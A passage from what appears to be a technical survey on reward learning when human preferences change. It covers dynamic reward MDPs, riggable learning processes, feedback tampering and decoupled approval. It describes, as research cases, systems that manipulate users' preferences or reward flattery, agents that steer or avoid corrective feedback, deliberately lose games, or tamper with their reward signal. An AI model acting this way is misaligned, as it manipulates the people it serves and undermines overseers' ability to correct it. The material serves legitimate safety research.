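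PEARL tracks its average prediction error for each user, with recent errors counting most. It chooses the reply with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × average error × uncertainty about the reply.

If a rating is further from the prediction than that user's average error, PEARL also becomes less certain about replies with similar features. For example, suppose the average error is 0.1 and PEARL predicts a rating of 0.8, but the user gives 0.3. The error of 0.5 raises the average to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. Uncertainty now counts almost four times as much in the choice of the next reply, so PEARL is more likely to try something different.

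Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings from PRISM, using only cases with four replies whose ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. After the initial training, they reversed all of some users' ratings, so that those users' favorite replies became their least favorite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users whose ratings were reversed | PEARL | Keeps learning, always shows the predicted best | Stops learning | Random choice |
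|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Always choosing the best reply would have scored 0.875. With no reversals, PEARL scored 0.681 and the system that always showed the predicted best reply scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra caution lowered its score by only 0.003. With half the users reversed, the best method that used only a fixed number of recent ratings scored 0.560, barely better than chance. Most of PEARL's advantage over the system that stopped learning came from continuing to learn, which accounted for 6 of the 10 points when half the users reversed.

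Reversing all of a user's ratings is a severe but unrealistic test. PEARL is designed on the assumption that people usually change only some of their preferences, whereas a full reversal changes all of them, including any liking for accuracy. PEARL also responds to surprising ratings whatever their cause, so a careless click can make it forget as much as a real change of taste does.

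## Raters whose preferences change during the interaction

PEARL and similar methods are designed to detect changes in a user's taste quickly, but they treat those changes as independent of the system. A system can also cause them, as when a music service plays jazz until the listener comes to like it. The service could then track the new taste perfectly, even though the listener would have objected beforehand to having their taste changed this way.

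### Dynamic reward Markov decision processes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each state θ comes with its own reward function.
- A, the system's actions.
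- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state of the world and of the person.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that someone in state θ gives to a step.

Here the system's action can change a person's θ to a different θ′, whereas in Boutilier's model and in assistance games θ′ always equals θ. θ covers everything that affects the person's judgments, including beliefs and moods, because reward learning doesn't separate these from preferences.

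In the earlier models, the difficulty was inferring the hidden θ. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function and how its actions change the person, but it still has to decide which reward function to satisfy.

For example, a listener values a pop concert at 1 and an opera at 0. A service can change the listener's taste so that the pop concert is worth 0 and the opera 3. The service first decides whether to make this change, and the change itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It then provides one of the two performances.

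| What the service does | Score by the initial preferences | Score by the changed preferences | Score by the preferences held at the concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the listener alone, supplies pop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the listener alone, supplies opera | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Changes the listener, supplies pop | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the listener, supplies opera | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the listener's preferences never changed, only the first column would matter, and pop would be the right answer. If they can change, a policy that changes them and supplies opera scores 3 by the final preferences and 0 by the initial ones. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

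The ambiguity remains even if the designer adds θ to the state and solves an ordinary decision problem, because the designer still has to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. Using the current θ is only one option.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They define influence as making someone's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

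| Objective | What it counts | When it rewards influence | When it blocks welcome change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the preferences held at that step | Later satisfaction outweighs the cost of the change | The change costs more satisfaction than it brings |
| Final reward | Every step, by the preferences held at the end | The changed person will approve more | The change makes the person harder to please |
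| Initial reward | Every step, by the preferences held at the start | Reaching the original goal also changes the person | The new preferences conflict with the old ones |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Those preferences favor actions that also change the person | The person would not have changed without help |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with influence forbidden | Never | The system would have to cause the change |
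| Myopic reward | Only the immediate reward | Influence pays off at once | The benefit comes later |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward function the designer picks | That function favors the result | That function opposes the result |
| ParetoUD | Policies at least as good as inaction by every reachable reward function, and that no other such policy improves on for one function without a loss for another | Every function accepts the result | Any function prefers inaction |

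In the concert example, a system optimizing the real-time or final objective would change the listener's taste and supply opera. Under the initial objective it would supply pop, as it would under the natural shifts objective if the listener's taste would otherwise have stayed the same. But both of these objectives score it just as highly for changing the listener's taste first and then supplying pop that the listener no longer enjoys. Under the constrained objective, the system would leave the listener's taste alone and supply pop. The myopic objective gives it no reason to change the listener's taste or to avoid doing so, so it would make the change if that gave the listener even slight immediate pleasure. Under the privileged objective, it would supply whichever music the chosen function ranks higher.

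Which options ParetoUD accepts depends on what counts as inaction. If the service would otherwise supply nothing, pop and opera are both acceptable, because neither scores below zero by either set of preferences. If it would otherwise supply pop, opera is unacceptable, because it scores one point lower than pop by the listener's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues also have to define inaction in their recommender system example. They count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

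### How each objective goes wrong

Real-time reward can favor changing a person's preferences, even though the person living through each moment gets to judge it. Suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Beforehand, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing such content at −100. Afterwards, he values being left alone at −100 and seeing the content at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 30, while showing him the content gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

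The problem gets worse when the system plans further ahead. If changing the concert listener's preferences lost 10 points once, but every later concert then brought 3 points instead of 1, the extra reward would make up for the loss after five concerts. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change.

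Maximizing real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when inaction scores higher at every step under both their initial and their changed preferences. Suppose someone values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before their preferences change, and at 25 and 20 afterward. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This comparison treats the scores from before and after the change as if they were on one scale, but they may not be comparable, even though they come from the same person.

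Designing a system to look only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use it than a far-sighted one. A system can also look further ahead than its designer realizes. If a recommender picks each video by predicted viewing time for the whole session, and the company keeps retraining the predictions on the results, the recommender will converge under ideal conditions on the policy that plans ahead.

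Optimizing the initial reward can push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though each step is worth −10 points by his new preferences. An assistant with the natural shifts objective does the same, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

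Carroll and colleagues compare these objectives with existing systems. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning resembles optimizing the real-time objective, because clicks come from the user's current state. RLHF for chatbots can resemble optimizing the final objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so flattery that wins them over counts as success. These comparisons are loose. For example, if raters judge transcripts of other people's conversations, the training rewards influence over the raters but not necessarily over the people in the transcripts.

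They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Simple examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't prove that every possible objective must fail.

Another argument comes closer to a general result. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once energized, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. An objective that uses only the numbers and the rules by which preferences change must treat the two cases the same way.

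One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that Bob comes to believe false things while Diana only gets off the couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

### Replies to the model

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Inaction always passes the first of ParetoUD's two tests, since it can't be worse than itself, but it can fail the second. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD has the system encourage one of the two careers. The objection is stronger for people whose possible selves disagree more.

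Kanwal and Tran would let systems influence people within limits. Their model separates a person's beliefs from their preferences, and the system's actions from the design of the interface. The system maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. For example, it must not create too much conflict between someone's short-term wants and long-term values, and the person must endorse the outcome on reflection.

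The second constraint uses the person's final preferences to evaluate the outcome, so it has the same weakness as the final objective, which is that a successfully manipulated person would endorse the result. The other constraints, including limits on manipulation, would have to prevent such manipulation, and someone has to set those limits. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point, not a complete solution.

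A system can also do harm by holding preferences still. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose personal assistants learn their values and pull them back towards what the assistant has learned. At each step, the assistant's model M and the user's values V change by

ΔM = λ(V − M)

ΔV = w(E − V) + α(M − V) + social influence + random exploration

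E stands for the values that best suit current conditions. λ is how fast the assistant updates, w how fast the user learns from experience, and α how strongly the assistant influences the user. If E moves at a steady speed v, and we leave out the last two terms, the user lags behind by

E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

The lag is v / w without the assistant and three times as long with it when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. An accurate but slow model of the user can therefore hold the user back. However, the simulation assumes that some values suit the times best, so it counts even justified resistance to change as a loss.

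Another response is to rely more on recent answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that lets the reward function drift over time and gives older answers exponentially less weight. This limits the losses from outdated data, whereas standard direct preference optimization gets worse. But if the system caused the drift, the method gradually discards evidence of what the person wanted before.

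### Learning from someone who is still learning

Alternatively, opera in the concert example may always have been worth 3 to this listener, who had never heard any. If so, the service revealed a preference rather than creating one.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before discovering a love of thrillers. As in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the true reward function R* stays fixed and the observer, called the predictor, sees only the person's choices. What the predictor can learn about R* depends on how the person learns.

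In one version, the viewer is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time:

regret = T × (highest R*) − Σ R*(a_t)

where a_t is the choice at time t and T is the number of choices. For a no-regret learner, the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then simply guess that the viewer's last choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, copying the viewer one step late adds at most 1 to the regret. A viewer who loses 10 points over 100 films therefore gives a predictor that loses at most 11.

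But the predictor can't learn how much the viewer likes the other genres, because someone who chooses a thriller every time might dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function from a no-regret learner.

In the other version, the viewer follows the logit formula, with a fixed reliability β and reward estimates that converge on the truth. The viewer still sometimes chooses worse options, and how often the viewer chooses them shows how much worse they are. If β is 1 and the viewer has watched 60 thrillers and 30 comedies, the predictor estimates that thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more.

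The viewer's early mistakes stay in these counts, but later choices gradually outweigh them. If the viewer's total error grows in proportion to √T, the predictor's grows roughly as √(T log T), so its average error still falls towards zero. The guarantee applies only once the viewer has tried every option, and it is weak for options the viewer rarely picks. It also assumes that the predictor knows β and only watches the viewer choose. If the predictor recommended the films, the counts would partly reflect its own recommendations.

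If the concert listener keeps choosing opera, this approach treats opera as having been better all along, so the later preferences count. The same choices also fit a DR-MDP, in which the service may have changed the listener's taste. A DR-MDP leaves open which preferences count.

### Telling a welcome change from an unwelcome one

A system therefore needs more information than the rater's choice to respect preference changes caused by learning and reflection but discount those caused by fatigue and manipulation.

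| Why the answers changed | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The rater learned something | What the rater believed before and after, and which beliefs are true |
| The rater thought it over | The rater's reasons, and whether the new view survives a delay and good counterarguments |
| The rater is tired, or has had enough of something | Whether the old answers return after a break |
| The rater has a new opinion of the system | What the rater thinks the system can do |
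| The system manipulated the rater | What the system showed and withheld, and how similar people answered without that exposure |

Some checks for changing preferences are routine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose labels drift. Other checks involve asking raters a specific question. Dandekar and colleagues found that people who had seen a crash video favored cautious driving. To check whether these people's opinion of the car had changed, the researchers asked them which skills it still needed.

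It also matters whether the rater's beliefs are true. If a service says a medicine has no side effects and the rater starts to choose it, the new choices look the same whether the claim is true or false. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could judge each step as the person would with correct beliefs. This would remove the reward for deceiving people. It wouldn't settle the opera case if the listener had correct beliefs both before and after their preferences changed.

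It would also help to ask in advance how the person feels about changing. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot express this directly, but they suggest letting a reward function score the change itself. If the listener initially gave 2 points to acquiring new musical tastes, changing the listener and supplying opera would score 2 by the initial preferences, compared with 1 for pop alone. If the listener initially gave the change −2 points, it would be undesirable by those preferences, however much the listener later enjoyed the opera.

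Sometimes the designer deliberately changes how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, trained raters to judge clips by a particular rule. A designer who records such training knows at least one reason why later answers differ from earlier ones.

### Experiments on people's later preferences

Several recent experiments have tested whether talking to an AI changes what people want from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly varied how hard it tried to build a relationship with them. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points.

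But at the end of the month, the wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points stronger among people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions. In a separate group that had only one conversation, Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference a month later. A company that trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people keep enjoying such a chatbot. A company that measured demand could count the growing wish for companionship as a success, even as people enjoyed the chatbot less.

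Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

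Judging by the group sizes in the paper's statistical tests, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen AI beforehand. Most of the gap therefore came from people who shifted towards humans after talking to one, although the two questions were not worded identically. These people also rated the human as less judgmental than they had expected, so many of them may have corrected a mistaken belief. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found a shift towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

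Broad preferences may be more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described their ideal AI for the PRISM dataset about 22 months earlier. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that their old description still represented their preferences. However, they saw the description before answering, and agreeing with an earlier answer is easier than giving the same answer again.

These studies tested conversations, not the queries used in preference learning. The closest evidence on queries comes from older psychology research, which Kanwal and Tran review. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Part of this change may only be apparent, because someone who rates two options equally and then picks A may have liked A slightly more all along. A second rating would tend to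 show that preference even if choosing had changed nothing. But if the effect is real, it is strongest for close comparisons, which are often chosen in active query selection.

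## Learning processes that the agent can steer

A system can influence what it learns even if nobody's preferences change. For example, the music service does better if it asks the father who likes jazz than if it asks the daughter who likes metal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learning system has this kind of choice and what can go wrong if it does.

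Some agents learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. The rater's answers then help determine the agent's score, so an agent trained to raise its score may learn to draw out answers that make a high score easier to get.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Their running example is a child who asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. R_B is the reward function for becoming a banker, and R_D is the one for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child gets 10 points if the goal is R_B and only 1 if it is R_D.

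A history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed, here one question and one answer. A learning process, written ρ, is any rule that assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) for every possible history. This definition is deliberately broad, so an agent that writes a goal on a piece of paper, reads it and adopts it also has a learning process.

The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

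V(π) = Σ over h of P(h | π, ξ) × Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

where ξ is its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with for the environments it might be in, and R(h) is the total reward that R gives to the history. The agent's score comes from whichever reward function it has at the end. Nothing in the formula penalizes it for steering towards an easy one.

To check whether the agent can steer, we can average the reward functions themselves instead of the scores:

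E(π) = Σ over h of P(h | π, ξ) × Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ) × R

The result is a mixture, such as ½R_B + ½R_D. The learning process is unriggable if this mixture is the same for every policy, from every point the agent can reach, and riggable otherwise.

A stronger condition requires the reward function to be a fact about the environment. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links each environment μ to reward functions so that

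P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can choose how much to learn about its environment, but it can't change which environment that is. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because no policy changes the prior probability of each environment. Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a person's reward function that develops the same way under every policy as it would have without the system.

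### One question under three priors

The child's rule, "do what the parent says", can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Mixture after asking the mother | Mixture after asking the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Uninfluenceable |
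| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is one fact to discover, and the child can ask either one. If the child knows that they disagree, it learns nothing by asking and chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother because her answer is worth 10 and the father's is worth 1.

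With independent parents, the child can't shift the odds towards banking, but the process is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. η would have to link this environment to R_B in the first case and to R_D in the second, and no rule can do both.

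This process is also fragile, because extra knowledge can make it riggable even when the rule stays the same. Suppose the child overhears the father recommending medicine to a neighbor, and the rule still counts only the answer to a direct question. Asking the father now leads to 1 point for certain, while asking the mother gives an even chance of 10 or 1, which averages 5.5.

### Winning by losing

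An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colors.

The agent has an even chance of each reward function whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing white gets its point if white fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses deliberately. The unriggable condition covers how likely each reward function is overall, but not whether the agent gets it in the right circumstances.

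Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same mixture after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same best behavior. This sounds reassuring, but the construction can be strange. For the independent parents, one suitable rule is:

- If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D.
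- If both would say "doctor", it is 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B.
- If they would disagree, it is 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D is R_B, as it should be. The child now learns about a fixed fact, but neither parent ever recommended 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D.

In the chess example, the proof adds environments in which the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails if it swaps them. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the paper, acknowledges that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. The agent still loses the game on purpose, so a process can meet the formal condition for learning a fact and yet reward the wrong behavior.

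### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes have a further problem. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point whichever goal the child ends up with.

| | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Goal the child ends up with | Child's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

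Asking the father is better by 1 point under either reward function. The child asks the mother anyway, because asking her scores 9 by R_B, while asking the father scores only 1 by R_D. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. It means following a policy whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other policy, by every reward function the agent might learn.

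They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabeling of its reward functions would make the agent do it. The relabeling condition is needed because, without the 1-point cost, the child's process is still riggable, but asking the mother is no worse than asking the father by either reward function, so the child sacrifices nothing.

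The proof shows how to construct the harmful case. If asking the mother leads to one reward function and asking the father to another, replace them as follows:

| | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function the mother's answer leads to | 1 | 2 |
| Reward function the father's answer leads to | −1 | 0 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother in both rows. But asking the mother leads to the first row, where it scores 1, while asking the father leads to the second row, where it scores 0. The theorem shows that nothing in a riggable learning process prevents the agent from wasting reward like this. Whether a real system would do so depends on its actual rewards.

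### Answers as evidence and answers as goals

One objection is that a properly designed learner couldn't steer itself in this way. If it treats answers as evidence, it can't expect any question to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because it should already have made any change it could predict. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose the child thinks banking and medicine are equally likely to be the right career. The mother says "banker" 80% of the time if banking is right and 40% of the time if medicine is, so overall she says it 60% of the time. Hearing "banker" raises the probability of banking to 67%, and hearing "doctor" lowers it to 25%. The expected probability after hearing her answer is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%, the same as before. If the child already knows what the mother will say, her answer won't change the probability, so there is no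 reason to seek it out.

Armstrong replies that this principle is the unriggable condition. The problem arises when a designer makes the answer define the goal, so that the mother saying "banker" makes banking right rather than being evidence that it is. An agent with that goal has a reason to collect an answer it could already predict.

The two kinds of design can be hard to tell apart. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI asks a guard at random and accepts the answer, the learning process is proper, though it learns the wrong thing half the time. If the AI must first find out for certain which guard is honest and then accept that guard's answer, the process sounds more careful but is riggable. When death is easier to supply and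 the honest guard will probably say "cake", the AI can avoid becoming certain who is honest. It could also take control of the honest guard before asking and force the answer "death".

Even a Bayesian learner is protected only if the probabilities it uses to interpret answers match how people really answer. Suppose the child can also ask a leading question, and the mother answers "banker" 95% of the time if banking is right and 85% of the time if medicine is.

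| Question | How the child interprets the answer | Average probability of banking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | With the neutral question's probabilities | 50% |
| Leading | With the leading question's probabilities | 50% |
| Leading | With the neutral question's probabilities | 62.5% |

In the last row, the mother says "banker" 90% of the time, and the child treats each of those answers as if it came from a neutral question, so choosing the leading question raises the expected probability of banking. The child doesn't need to understand why. An agent trained by trial and error could find that some questions are followed by higher scores, while the response model that interprets the answers stays the same.

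The effects of wording, order and extra options described in earlier sections can allow rigging. If the response model leaves out one of these effects and the agent controls it, the agent can shift what it expects to learn.

### Using the answer that a default policy would have produced

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an agent whose goal is written on a message in an envelope. If the goal is defined as whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can set its own goal by replacing the message. Replacing the message has no effect if the goal is defined as what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on.

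In general, the designer picks a default policy, π₀, and uses the reward function that the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent does. The agent can still gather evidence about what the default policy would have led to. In the parent example, if the default policy is to ask the mother, her answer is the one that counts, whether or not the child asks her.

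They tested this on a small grid. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother. Money is one square to the north and worth 10 under R_B, and a stethoscope is one square to the south and worth 1 under R_D. Each turn costs 0.1. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and until then its goal is half R_B and half R_D. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the "true" score in the table is based on her answer.

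| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
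| They agree, but on which career is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents can predict the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn, while the standard agent takes five because its goal becomes R_B only after it has visited the mother. The detour sacrifices reward with certainty, since going straight north is better under both reward functions.

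In the second row, asking would change the standard agent's goal to R_D, under which it could score at most 1. If it doesn't ask, its goal remains a half-and-half mixture, under which the money is worth 5. It therefore avoids the question, even though it could already predict the answer, and scores 4.9 under that mixture. Under the true reward function, it gains nothing and loses 0.1 for the move.

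When the parents are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. The agent averages 5.2 if he agrees with the mother, but if he disagrees, it brings back the wrong object and scores −0.3. These cases are equally common, so the true average is 2.45.

The counterfactual agent does well partly because of how Armstrong and colleagues define the true score. They chose a default policy that leads to the mother and scored both agents by her answer. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have counted, and the standard agent's 5.2 with independent parents would have been its true score. The experiment shows that the remedy stops the agent from asking pointless questions or refusing to ask, but it doesn't show that the agent asks the right person.

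### Causal diagrams of feedback tampering

Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to an incentive for feedback tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "feedback tampering" to mean an agent's influence over how people train or update its reward function, and analyzes it with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what.

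An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a causal diagram of the system has a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to the agent's reward. In an ordinary system, one path runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward, which is how the designer wants the agent to earn it. Another runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. Without this second path, the agent has no reason to tamper with the reward function, but the path's presence doesn't prove that tampering would increase the reward, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

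Everitt and colleagues' main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on special squares that directly change the reward for rocks or diamonds. Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy for several designs.

| What the agent optimizes | What it does |
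|---|---|
| Whatever reward function is in place at each step | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later updates on its own actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Its present reward function, planning as if no update would ever affect its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or change the rewards, and gathers diamonds |
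| The user's intended reward function, inferred from what the user says | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| The reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

The last two designs are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Robots in assistance games also learn by inferring the intended reward function. Under certain assumptions, such a robot's only reason to influence people's feedback is to make the feedback more informative. These assumptions include that the feedback doesn't directly affect anything else in the world and that it reveals nothing except what people want.

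An agent that seeks better information can still cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. This design also needs a response model, which the designer has to supply because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't learn the model from data alone. Everitt and colleagues note that a model of an approximately rational person doesn't describe answers that the agent has tampered with. The leading question above is a small example of the same problem.

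The counterfactual design does not need such a model. The agent can learn from experience what causes people's updates and predict what the updates would have been under the default policy, provided the causes are the same in both cases. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

### What it costs to rule out influence

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behavior can affect whether and how they modify it. To make a process unriggable, a designer must specify a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

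People want to be able to revise a system's goals because they expect to make mistakes. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. An agent that infers the intended reward function may ignore a correction that its response model wrongly treats as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever change the learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it causes problems.

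The designer also has to choose the default policy. If the agent does nothing by default, there may be no answers to learn from. If it asks questions by default, the designer's choice of questions affects the result, as with the mother and father. The agent can't influence that choice, but the designer can get it wrong.

A goal can also be uninfluenceable and still be bad. Doing the opposite of whatever the mother would have said is as uninfluenceable a goal as obeying her. A critical comment published with *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose fixed goal is to make its human teacher smile. The learning process is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change this goal, but the agent has a strong reason to drug the teacher. The comment concludes that a useful condition would have to treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

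Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there are compromise processes that are almost unriggable and easier to specify and modify.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead accept that the agent can corrupt its feedback and try to keep training from rewarding it for doing so. In their example, a personal assistant that asks its user for satisfaction ratings could learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

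Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is given its long-term consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to judge the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the supervisor judged.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to the next feedback the agent receives. The agent does each half the time.

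| | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| The agent asks about an independently drawn action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Without decoupling, training favors pressing the button. With decoupling, the agent presses the button in half of all steps, whichever action it asks about, so the corruption adds an average of 5 to the scores of both actions. Working therefore still scores 1 higher on average. The corruption cancels because its average is the same for every action the agent might ask about, which is also why a trainer's standard of comparison cancels in COACH.

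Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving a block. The approval came from a network they had trained with the true rewards.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
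| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with feedback the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering, but most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval alone. An agent trained on immediate approval has no reason to go out of its way to reach the blocks, although it still moved them when it passed close by. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result depends on the task. These two rows are for one of the paper's two learning algorithms; with the other, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

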